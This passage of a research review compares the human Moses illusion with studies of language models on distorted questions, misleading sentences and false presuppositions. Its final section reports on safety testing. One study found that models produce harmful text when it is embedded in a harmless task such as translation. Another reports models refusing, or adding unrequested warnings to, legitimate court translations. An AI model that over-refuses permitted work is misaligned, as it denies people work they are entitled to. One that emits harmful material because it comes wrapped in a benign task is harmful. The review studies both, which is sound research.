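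Speckmann and Unkelbach then ran two experiments, with 613 students in total, in which some students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while others received only a flat fee. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12 on top of the €4 fee. The table gives the average numbers of responses, out of 20 distorted and 20 sound questions.

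| Gain or loss per answer | Error missed | Error caught | "Don't know" to a distorted question | Sound question rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 2.22 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 | 2.20 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 | 2.20 |

Students who stood to lose money missed slightly fewer errors, mainly because they skipped more questions. They also caught slightly more errors, but this difference was not reliable, and students rejected sound questions equally often at every level of pay. The money therefore made them less willing to risk an answer, without changing their sensitivity to errors or their readiness to object. The reduction in misses was statistically significant in the combined data, but in only one of the two experiments.

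These results make laziness an unlikely explanation for the illusion, since people who had a reason to make the effort still missed the errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach argue that partial matching is a feature of how memory works, not a way of saving effort. Larger payments might have had a larger effect, but the highest rate was already substantial for a short experiment with students.

Suspicion may help more than money. Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) found that people exposed to a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion, were less likely to fall for the Moses question. But making people suspicious is also the most direct way to shift their criterion, so that they more readily call any question wrong. This result is therefore little evidence of greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell distorted questions from sound ones, unless people still accept sound questions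 as often as before.

Expertise helps too. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields and asked them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil, though they were searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

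Studying the relevant fact shortly beforehand did little to improve detection in Reder and Kusbit's experiments, so having the fact about the forty-niners fresh in memory may not fully explain this benefit. A historian also knows many things that distinguish a gold rush from an oil boom, and partial matching predicts that such differences expose a wrong word. The preceding question in Kamas and colleagues' study may have given ordinary participants a little of the same advantage.

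### Does noticing need slow thought?

Many psychologists explain the Moses illusion with two kinds of thinking. In their view, the answer "two" comes to mind quickly and without effort, and a person notices the error only by stopping to think. Studies of mental load seem to support this. Participants in Büttner (2012) and Mata, Ferreira and Reis (2013) fell for the illusion more often when they had to do a second task while dealing with distorted questions.

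Load experiments show that noticing takes mental resources, but they don't show when it happens. A person might sometimes notice the wrong name immediately and sometimes only after reflection, and load could interfere with either. To tell these apart, Beucler and colleagues asked participants to answer each question twice.

Beucler and colleagues' first experiment used 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and 100 American participants. Before each question, participants had to memorize the positions of four crosses in a grid. They then had five seconds to give the first answer that came to mind. Next, they rated their confidence and picked out the grid they had seen. Finally, they saw the question again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. The researchers left out trials in which a participant missed the deadline or misremembered the grid,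 because that participant might have used the time or attention to think about the question.

Five seconds is short for this task. In a separate group with no time limit and no grid, correct objections took an average of 7.2 seconds. That group's overall accuracy was 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.9% for final answers in the main experiment, so people who gave a quick first answer apparently didn't stick to it merely to seem consistent.

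A second experiment made the first stage harder, with a four-second deadline and five dots in a larger grid. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in both experiments.

| Experiment and type of question | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sound | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| 1, distorted | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| 2, sound | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| 2, distorted | 13.3% | 34.4% |

Participants were clearly better at noticing distorted questions when they had extra time to think. Their accuracy on sound questions did not fall, which suggests that they became better at telling the two kinds apart and not just more suspicious. But many of them did not need the extra time. In the first experiment, an average of 46.1% of the final answers that correctly rejected a distorted question had been correct from the start. If noticing always required slow thought, that figure should have been close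 to zero.

Participants were right both times on 19% of distorted questions. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because random choices among the four options would be right both times on about 6%. Guessing also can't explain their wrong first answers, 86% of which would have been right for the original question, such as "two" for the Ark.

A defender of the slow-thought account could reply that five seconds still left some time to think. This objection has some support, because the share of correct final answers that had been correct from the start fell to 28.1% under the stricter conditions of the second experiment, and an even heavier load might reduce it further. Beucler and colleagues accept that they could not rule out all deliberation. But they point out that participants were already losing almost a third of trials because they missed deadlines or forgot grids, and that if every quick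 correct answer counts as hidden deliberation, no experiment could disprove the account.

Good evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people sometimes notice the wrong word quickly and sometimes only after thinking. Most of the time they miss it, even when they have time to think. Participants in both experiments failed on nearly two-thirds of distorted questions despite having unlimited time and a second look at the question.

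Participants reread each question before giving a final answer, so the second look itself might explain the improvement. A third experiment, with 200 participants, avoided this problem by showing participants each question only once, either under load and a deadline or with free time to think. It also compared strong and weak impostors.

| Impostor | Caught under load and a deadline | Caught with free time |
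|---|---|---|
| Strong (Moses) | 13.5% | 30.1% |
| Weak (Goliath) | 28.9% | 47.2% |

Letting people take their time raised detection by 17 or 18 percentage points even when they read only once, so rereading is not the main reason that thinking helps. Using a wrong name that resembled the right one less closely helped about as much when people were hurried as when they were not, so resemblance evidently matters from the first few seconds.

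Beucler and colleagues explain this as a competition between two intuitions. The question brings "two" to mind, but it may also bring to mind that the man was Noah, and the stronger intuition determines the first answer. Partial matching theorists had proposed that people first detect a mismatch and then inspect it carefully. Beucler and colleagues argue that the inspection can sometimes be quick too.

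Quick detection of a wrong word is still rarer than quick correct answers in comparable experiments on logic. With syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, 87.6% of correct final answers had been correct from the start. Beucler and colleagues speculate that people can practise a logical rule until it becomes automatic, whereas they have to search for a different fact for every distorted question. This fits the finding that expertise helps, since a historian has practised retrieving the relevant facts.

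### Doubt behind a wrong answer

The confidence ratings test the other half of the slow-thought account, which holds that people who give the wrong answer are unaware of any problem. If so, someone who answers "two" should be equally confident whether the question mentions Moses or Noah.

Participants were less confident when they missed the wrong word. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 72.1% for wrong first answers to distorted questions, compared with 90.3% for correct first answers to undistorted ones. In the second, the figures were 70.7% and 87%. Beucler and colleagues call this error sensitivity, meaning that people who answered wrongly still showed some sign of having noticed a problem. Because participants rated their confidence immediately after a hurried answer, the doubt seems to arise without much reflection.

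Some of the gap probably has a duller cause. People who don't know the story of the Ark will be unsure of their answer to either version of the question. On sound questions, many of them answer wrongly and so drop out of the comparison, but on distorted questions they stay in it. A fairer baseline is the average confidence across all answers to sound questions, right and wrong. Wrong answers to sound questions had an average confidence of 39.7%, so for the first experiment the baseline is roughly:

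(0.891 × 90.3%) + (0.109 × 39.7%) ≈ 85%

On this estimate, lack of knowledge could explain about 5 points of the 18-point gap. The other 13 points are still substantial evidence of doubt.

A person who is 72% confident in "two" is still fairly sure of it, so this kind of doubt doesn't mean they know the question is wrong. If intuitions compete, doubt should also grow when the error is easier to see, but the evidence for this is less certain. In the first and third experiments, participants doubted their wrong answers more on questions whose errors were easier to catch quickly. The second experiment showed no reliable link, and the link in the third was no longer reliable when "don't know" responses were excluded. Weak impostors doubled the rate of quick detection but made no clear difference to confidence in wrong answers, which was 73.4% with weak impostors and 74.3% with strong ones.

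Doubt was more clearly linked to correction. Participants were least confident in the first answers they later changed. Those who gave a wrong answer both times had been more confident at the start, and the evidence that they had doubts was weaker. In the first experiment, that evidence was no longer statistically reliable once Beucler and colleagues removed the "don't know" responses, which they had counted as errors.

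## Language models given distorted questions and misleading sentences

Researchers can test language models with the psychologists' questions, but those questions may be in the models' training data. The Moses question appears in textbooks and articles that also explain the trick, so a model trained on that text could answer "it was Noah" without checking the question for errors.

### The first tests

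In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) avoided this problem by having assistants who did not know the hypothesis write 50 new distorted questions. One question asked where on their bodies whales have their gills. Another asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. The researchers put these questions to a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to 455 people, each of whom saw only one question.

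When a model gave the tempting answer, such as "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked a separate question about the underlying fact, such as where the Sagrada Familia is. If the model got this wrong, it lacked the knowledge, so they did not count its first answer as an illusion. This check is cleaner than the same check with people, because the reset removes the distorted question from the model's context.

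GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from 2022, missed the error on 72% of the questions despite having the relevant fact, and caught it on 18%. People missed it 64% of the time and caught it 26% of the time, but nobody checked whether they knew the facts, so some of their misses may have been due to ignorance. Smaller models seldom showed the illusion. About half of GPT-3-babbage's responses were nonsense or showed that it lacked the relevant fact, and the illusion can't occur without that fact.

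The chat models that followed did far better, with ChatGPT-3.5 catching 74% of the errors and ChatGPT-4 catching 88%. Size is unlikely to explain the improvement, because ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about as large as GPT-3-davinci-003. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that training on dialogues and human ratings may have helped, but OpenAI had published too little about that training for them to test the idea. The chat models also caught these errors without writing out their reasoning first, whereas they usually wrote out their steps when solving maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

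Hagendorff and colleagues also raised the older model's detection rate without retraining it. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised the rate from 18% to 54%, and showing it ten or more other distorted questions with correct responses raised it to over 64%. But every question in the test contained an error, and a model that has just seen ten faulty questions may object to the next one whether or not it is faulty. These gains could therefore reflect a lower criterion for objecting rather than better sensitivity to errors. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the chat models' success.

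### Does it matter how closely the wrong word is related?

People miss strong impostors, such as Moses for Noah, more often than weak ones, such as Goliath. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model. They took 54 trivia questions from Hannon and Daneman's materials. One asked which famous comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white dog. In the distorted versions, Snoopy was a cat (a strong impostor) or a mouse (a weak one). The models could answer or say "wrong", and each model received every question 1,000 times.

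| Word in the question | ChatGPT reported an error | Vicuna reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Right word | 0% | 0.2% |
| Strong impostor | 13% | 2.2% |
| Weak impostor | 17% | 1.7% |

ChatGPT's rates differ in the same direction as people's, but by only 4 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for Hannon and Daneman's participants. The difference was statistically significant at first, but not after Cai and colleagues removed the items that published papers had used as examples. Running each question 1,000 times makes the rate for that question precise but doesn't make up for having few questions. The result is therefore weak evidence that relatedness matters for ChatGPT as it does for people. Vicuna almost never objected to anything, and its rates alone don't show whether it knew that Snoopy is a dog.

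ChatGPT caught 13% to 17% of errors in Cai and colleagues' study, while ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. The studies used different questions and allowed different responses. Hagendorff and colleagues' models could correct the error and still answer the question. In Cai and colleagues' study, ChatGPT had to say "wrong" instead of answering, which may have made it less likely to object.

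ChatGPT's low false-alarm rate also suggests that its misses may have come largely from a bias against answering "wrong". The rate at which it reported errors in sound questions rounds to 0%. Even if the true rate was 0.5%, the highest that would round down, its sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.4 for strong impostors and 1.6 for weak ones, with a criterion of about 1.8 for both. A judge with that sensitivity and a neutral criterion would catch more than three-quarters of the errors. However, the standard formulas are not very reliable at such extreme rates.

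### Sentences that fool people

Some sentences mislead people without contradicting any fact. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until the reader tries to say what it compares. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested four models on this type of sentence and two others.

One of the others was "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take to mean that we should treat even trivial head injuries. Literally, it means that we should ignore all head injuries. It is the same kind of sentence as "No test is too difficult to fail", and this kind gave the clearest support for good-enough processing in Paape's experiment. The third was "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". The word "ever" needs a negative such as "no" that applies to the main clause, but here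 "no" applies only to the villager.

Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models anything. Instead, they used the probabilities that the models assign to words. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context, so an unexpected word has high surprisal. Perplexity summarises the surprisal of a whole sentence of N words:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

perplexity = 2^(sum of the surprisals / N)

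For each illusion, Zhang and colleagues compared the misleading sentence with a similar one that people clearly reject. If a model is fooled the way people are, the misleading sentence should have lower surprisal or perplexity than the rejected one. The table lists the models that showed this pattern.

| Sentence type | By perplexity of the sentence | By surprisal of one key word |
|---|---|---|
| "More people have been to Russia than I have" | BERT, RoBERTa | None |
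| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | None | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| "The hunter who no villager believed…" | None | All four |

The fourth model was GPT-2. No model showed the human pattern for all three types on either measure. Judging by surprisal, all four models seemed to show the illusion for the sentence about the hunter, but some also showed an illusion when "didn't" or "never" replaced "no", which doesn't fool people. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models are more prone to grammatical illusions than to illusions of meaning, and that none of the four is a good model of human reading.

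The models may have resisted the head injury illusion because they could not work out either meaning of the sentence, rather than because they read it more carefully. To be fooled, a reader has to arrive at the sensible meaning that the sentence seems to express. All four models had trouble with related sentences containing several negatives, and with one construction they assigned a higher probability to the implausible version than to the plausible one.

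Cong and Rayz reached a more positive conclusion about the first sentence type in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (2025). They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the acceptability of "More Brazilians made sandwiches than…" with three different endings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, they asked the model and 24 people to say who had made fewer sandwiches. The approximate human acceptability ratings come from an earlier study.

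| Ending | Human rating | Model rating | People chose the phrase before "did" | Model chose the phrase before "did" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Americans did" (sound) | 6.5 | 5.55 | 76% | 75% |
| "the Americans did" (strong illusion) | 5.5 | 5.50 | 91% | 89% |
| "the American did" (weak illusion) | 4.5 | 5.10 | 93% | 75% |

The model ranked the endings in the same order as people did, but it barely distinguished the strong illusion from the sound sentence. It did not rate everything highly, since clearly unacceptable sentences averaged 3.05. Cong and Rayz had expected models to correct the sentence rationally, by working out what the writer probably meant. They thought a reader who did this would always choose "Americans", because that turns each sentence into a proper comparison. Like people, the model mostly chose whatever phrase came just before "did", which Cong and Rayz took as a sign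 of good-enough processing.

The ratings are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o-mini accepted a faulty sentence, but the choices are weaker evidence of how it did so. A careful reader could repair the sentence to mean that the Brazilians made sandwiches more often than the Americans did, and would then also choose "the Americans". A model that copied the nearest matching phrase would give the same answer without processing the comparison.

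ChatGPT's responses to another kind of sentence fit rational correction better. Cai and colleagues used "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter had received anything. ChatGPT said yes to such sentences 92% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the wording was "gave the daughter to the candle". People show the same difference, probably because a writer is more likely to leave out a "to" by mistake than to add one. No single kind of processing explains all of these results, but the studies used different models and different sentences.

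### Why the choice of measure changes the verdict

Cong and Rayz got different results when they measured surprisal instead of asking for ratings. Averaged over whole sentences, surprisal did not distinguish strong illusions, weak illusions and sound sentences from one another. At the word "did", surprisal was lowest for the strong illusion, so the faulty sentence was more predictable to the models at that point than the sound one. People never rated the strong illusion above the sound sentence. Taken alone, the ratings would suggest that models resemble people, but the surprisal results give reason to doubt it.

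Surprisal and a model's ratings or answers both draw on the same next-word probabilities, but they measure different things. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it, and a word can be unexpected because it is rare, ungrammatical or false. A rating or answer depends on how the model uses the sentence when asked about it, how the question is worded, and how the model tends to use a scale. Perplexity is harder to interpret because it averages over every word. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared a misleading sentence about teenagers who have "used" TikTok with one about teenagers who have "installed" it, so perplexity could differ because of that verb alone.

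Beucler and colleagues found that people who missed a wrong word were less sure of their answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) looked for a similar sign in five models, using 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum. Half of the questions rested on a false presupposition, meaning they took something false for granted. The chance that a model's confidence ranked a random faulty question as more doubtful than a random sound one was between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking directly whether the question was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

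A probe might still find a difference that doesn't show in the model's answer or confidence, but it can also succeed for the wrong reason. Detectors scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on SelfAware, an older set of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* attributes most of that success to differences in genre and vocabulary between the two kinds of question. A detector could therefore score well by using a question's style, without detecting anything wrong with the question.

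### A word swapped in the model's own reply

The distorted questions all come from a user, and a model may answer them out of something like politeness. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) removed that possibility by altering the model's own reply. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models on 100 simple factual questions, with 100 substitute words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for shared false memories.

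Three of the 19 models also served as judges and labelled the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies contained a comment that a word was out of place, and 12% to 48% still contained the correct answer. Most replies, 62% to 97%, became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word. Fewer than one in a thousand mentioned that a word had been replaced. When a reply included a comment on the odd word, the usual explanation given was something else, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake by the user. One reply about Australia's capital began with "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra".

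In all 19 models, surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an ordinary reply to the same question. The size of the increase did not predict whether a model would comment on the odd word. The increase was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which commented in 13% of replies. It was only a third as large in Qwen2.5-14B, which commented most often.

This shows that a model's predictions can change without any comment in its reply. It doesn't show that the models detected an error and didn't mention it, because any text becomes harder to predict after a random word breaks the grammar. The software also kept replacing "the" inside any comment a model made about the problem, which may explain some of the incoherence.

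Unlike "Moses" in the Moses illusion, "scarf" in place of "the" fits neither the grammar nor the topic, so it is an even weaker impostor than "Goliath". People notice such words nearly every time. If models often fail to mention them, resemblance to the right word can't be the reason. However, the models weren't told to report errors, whereas participants in the Moses experiments usually were. A better comparison would replace a name in the reply with a closely related one and ask the model to report mistakes.

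### A broader meaning of "semantic illusion"

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term "semantic illusion" differently. To separate a model's avoidable confident errors from its unavoidable ones, they ask an ordinary trivia question and, if the answer is wrong, ask it again, reworded without added hints. They also vary the instructions and the settings that control randomness. They then give the wrong answer one of three labels.

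| Result of asking again | Label |
|---|---|
| At least one answer is correct | Semantic illusion |
| None is correct, but at least one expresses uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
| None is correct and none expresses uncertainty | Confabulation |

In tests on two open models, with about ten rewordings, 62% of wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When an instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. Methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and fix errors corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with 4% of the confabulations.

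This definition is much broader than the psychologists' because the question doesn't have to contain a wrong word. If a model names the wrong capital for a country but gets it right when the question is reworded, Kim and colleagues would call the first answer a semantic illusion. A psychologist would call it a failure of recall, because the question contained no anomaly for the model to miss.

The definition also excludes some cases that psychologists would include. Every equivalent wording of the Moses question still includes the false claim that Moses took the animals. A model that answered "two" each time would therefore count as confabulating, even if it correctly said in a separate conversation that Noah built the Ark. Hagendorff and colleagues' check would count the same answers as illusions, because it uses a direct question about the fact instead of the distorted one.

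The label also depends on how many rewordings the researcher tries. For a typical question labelled a semantic illusion, one model answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and the other 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each independent attempt would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten attempts, and about a 79% chance in thirty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more rewordings can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse. They found that labels mostly settled after about ten rewordings, which makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

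### New questions in 2026

More recent tests suggest that the improvement Hagendorff and colleagues saw in chat models did not end the problem. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, hosts BullshitBench, a set of nonsense questions by Peter Gostev that has been run on more than 80 models. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. Three language models, one of them a Claude model, judge the answers and agree on about 80% of the outcomes. The trend is too large for some disagreement to erase, but the benchmark measures only objections to nonsense, so a model could also raise its score by objecting more often to everything.

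Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested which false or unsupported statements models accept. Each test added an unsupported claim to a school maths problem. One problem mentions 14 items belonging to Jones but gives no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When it began with the claim that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

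The same happened across 150 problems and four small or medium-sized models. Models said a question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the unsupported claim in a calculation. The effect went in the same direction whether the person named was from the problem or a stranger. The result resembles what happened with Barton and Sanford's air crash question, in which a detail that helped readers choose a burial place also made them less likely to notice that the people were survivors.

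But using the price may not be a mistake. As Madiraju says, the phrase "given that Jones sells each for $3" normally invites the listener to assume the price. Nothing in the problem contradicts it, so there is no known fact for the model to overlook.

A smaller experiment avoids this objection. Madiraju took step-by-step solutions and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the solution, the model still reached the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% after a replacement. It flagged the wrong number in about a third of cases. This is closer to a semantic illusion, because the model had the information to find the error, but the error was harder to notice when there was a number it could use. The result comes from a single small model, Gemma-4-E2B.

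Madiraju also asked models to judge finished solutions, so they did not have to solve the problem themselves. The largest model rejected 29% of solutions that contained an invented supporting fact and 2% of intact ones. It could therefore tell them apart to some extent, but it accepted most of the solutions with invented facts. Some of those acceptances may be defensible, because the models were told to judge whether the answer followed.

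### Errors reported where there are none

A model can also make the opposite mistake and object to a sound question. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods that make models extract a question's assumptions and check whether they are true. Methods that caught more false assumptions generally also rejected more true ones.

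They traced the problem to the fact-checking step. One of their benchmarks, Syn-QA², pairs sound questions with versions in which another entity replaces the right one, much as Moses replaces Noah. The table shows the results when models judged the presuppositions without access to documents. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from these rates by counting every error on a true presupposition as a rejection.

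| Model | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92% | 26% | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 77% | 1.00 | −1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 74% | 0.78 | −1.03 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 96% | 85% | 0.75 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98% | 91% | 0.71 | −1.70 |

Gemma-4-E4B is the worst detector because it rejects nearly everything, which also gives it the best score in the first column. Gemini-3-Flash, the one large commercial model in the table, is clearly more sensitive than the others, but it too rejected about two-thirds of the true presuppositions in questions about cancer.

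Such false alarms matter because most real questions are sound. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found that about 13 contained a false presupposition. If each question had one presupposition to check, Qwen2.5-7B at the rates in the table would correctly object to 12 of those 13 and wrongly object to 64 of the other 87. With scores weighted to match this mix, answering the question directly scored higher than every method designed to catch false presuppositions.

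An opposite case shows that a high miss rate can be misleading. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on a user's own device answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises as if they were sound, far more than comparable models did. It also refused only one of 150 answerable questions. The paper concludes that the model fails to recognise when it should not answer. But these rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a criterion of about 1.5, which suggests that the model can tell the two sets apart fairly well but is very reluctant to object. The estimate is rough, because it depends on a single refusal and the two sets may have differed in more than their premises.

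### Memorised tricks

Memorised material can cause both misses and false alarms. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the Moses illusion with how models answer altered versions of a well-known riddle. A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father, and a surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When someone changes the story so that this answer no longer fits, models may still give it. As with Moses, the text is so similar to something familiar that the changed detail doesn't affect the answer.

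This error resembles partial matching, but people and models may match different things. A person compares the Ark question with a story. The riddle's exact wording may have appeared many times in a model's training data, so the model's error could depend on familiar strings of words rather than related meanings. A newly written question about a well-known fact would separate these explanations, because the model would not have seen its wording before.

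*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found a similar problem with pictures. Ullman altered ten famous visual illusions so that they were no longer misleading. In one, two lines that look different in length really are different. People have no trouble with such pictures, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini described most of them as illusions, and often said that the lines were equal. They also reported illusions in some plain control images. When the question called the picture a visual illusion, the models described nearly all the altered pictures as illusions. Ullman suggests that they were matching the pictures to similar ones in their training data, which would also explain how they identified the genuine illusions.

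The models Ullman tested are now old, but the design is still useful. A model that detects the error in the "Moses" question should also accept the same question with "Noah", and one that has memorised the trick may not. New questions, each in a distorted and a sound version, would guard against both memorisation and a shifted criterion, meaning a change in how readily a model reports errors in general. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new questions but had no sound versions, and Cai and colleagues used published questions with sound versions included.

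## Safety judgments when harmful material sits inside harmless text

Few studies of safety judgments measure false alarms as well as misses. The studies also differ in what surrounds the harmful material, so they can test different explanations of a miss. Chu and colleagues gave models a harmful passage and a harmless task, such as translation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful sentences with unrelated harmless ones and asked models to find the harmful sentences. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, left harmful requests unchanged and placed harmless documents beside them.

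### A harmful passage with a harmless task

Chu and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions write harmful passages, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The passages covered ten categories, ranging from hate to graphic violence, and averaged 311 tokens, or a few short paragraphs. They gave every passage to nine models with each of nine tasks, and used the same classifier to label the replies.

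On average, models gave harmful replies to 51.2% of translation requests, 40.0% of summary requests and 7.1% of requests for new posts on the passage's topic. Models varied widely. Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 95.6% of the passages, and Gemini-3-Pro did so for 61.4%. Across all nine tasks, the average was 4.3% for Llama 3, 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 35.5% for the much newer GPT-5.2, so later models were not always more cautious. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are about a year old, and the rates may not hold for the models that have replaced them.

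The differences between tasks don't show that models read more carefully when they write posts. A translation has to reproduce the passage, but a post on the same topic can leave out the harmful parts. The classifier counted such a post as harmless, just as it did a refusal. It also disagreed with human annotators on about a fifth of a sample of 600 replies.

This experiment provides little evidence about concealment. The passage made up nearly all of the prompt, so neither dilution nor a coherent harmless document can explain why models processed it. The experiment tests whether a harmless task leads a model to accept material that it would refuse to write on request. Kamas and colleagues found that removing the need to answer the Moses question made people only slightly better at noticing the wrong name.

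In a smaller experiment with 94 hate passages, Chu and colleagues asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the passage alone or their own knowledge as well. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts was 31.9 percentage points higher when it could use only the passage, and three other models showed smaller increases. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than text from a user. But a model restricted to a hateful passage has nothing harmless to draw on, which could explain the increase even if models filter both sources equally. Most of the models could recognise the harmful material, since they produced far fewer harmful translations when the instructions asked for a safety check first.

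### When a translation is the right response

Every passage in the main experiment was harmful, so a model that refused all translations would have had a perfect score. The test therefore cannot separate sensitivity (how well a model tells harmful text from harmless text) from criterion (how readily it refuses). Chu and colleagues argue that over-refusal could not occur in their test because the passages were severe violations with no educational purpose.

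Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of case documents, some of which describe sexual and violent crimes in detail. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from 100 severe extracts of the court's published rulings, in four languages. A refusal counts as an error, and so does an added warning, because the warning may influence how court staff see the case.

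| Model | Refused to translate | Translated but added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |

Some refusals had little to do with the content. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of translations of the same extracts into German. When Wuhrmann and colleagues repeated identical requests, the models sometimes responded differently, and this randomness accounted for 27% of the variation in responses.

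Qwen3 has the best score in this table, and a different version of Qwen3 had the worst translation score in Chu and colleagues' test. Both results would follow if these models translated almost anything. Such models would have a very high criterion for objecting, and neither test alone would show whether they can tell a court ruling from propaganda. Because the versions differ, this comparison is only suggestive.

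*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) scores translation in the opposite way to Chu and colleagues, treating the translation of a harmful request as a legitimate task and a refusal as an error. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because translating a question about how to make a weapon doesn't tell anyone how to make it, whereas translating instructions might. Refusals can also hinder safety work. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates comments into English before checking them for toxicity, so it can't check a comment that the model refuses to translate.

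Translation can also be harmful. Chu and colleagues note that an American court convicted a man of supporting Al Qaeda in ways that included translating its books and videos. Whether a translation does harm depends on what the text enables, who will read it and whether they could have read it anyway. A model given only a passage and an instruction to translate it usually can't determine the last two. The 51.2% figure is therefore a rate of compliance, and complying wasn't necessarily a mistake in every case.

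### Harmful sentences among random ones

Ghorbanpour and Fraser removed the distracting task. They gave three small open models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, mostly from social media. Software drew harmful and harmless sentences at random, so that the researchers could vary one property of the list at a time:

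- its length, from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main tests
- the share of harmful sentences, from 5% to 50%
- their position at the beginning, middle or end
- whether the harm was explicit, as in an insult, or only implied

Models found explicit harm more reliably than implied harm. When each kind made up a quarter of the list, models caught more of the explicit sentences, and a smaller share of their flags were mistaken. This is good evidence that salience improves sensitivity. It resembles the human result that people notice the wrong name more often when Goliath replaces Noah than when Moses does, although an insult is easy to spot because of its wording, and Goliath because he has so little in common with Noah.

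To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Models then found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences, and a smaller proportion of the sentences they flagged were harmful. The second change is weaker evidence that the models got worse, because adding harmless sentences lowers that proportion even when a judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge always catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half the sentences are harmful, 89% of those it flags will be harmful. If only 5% are harmful, 30% of those it flags will be.

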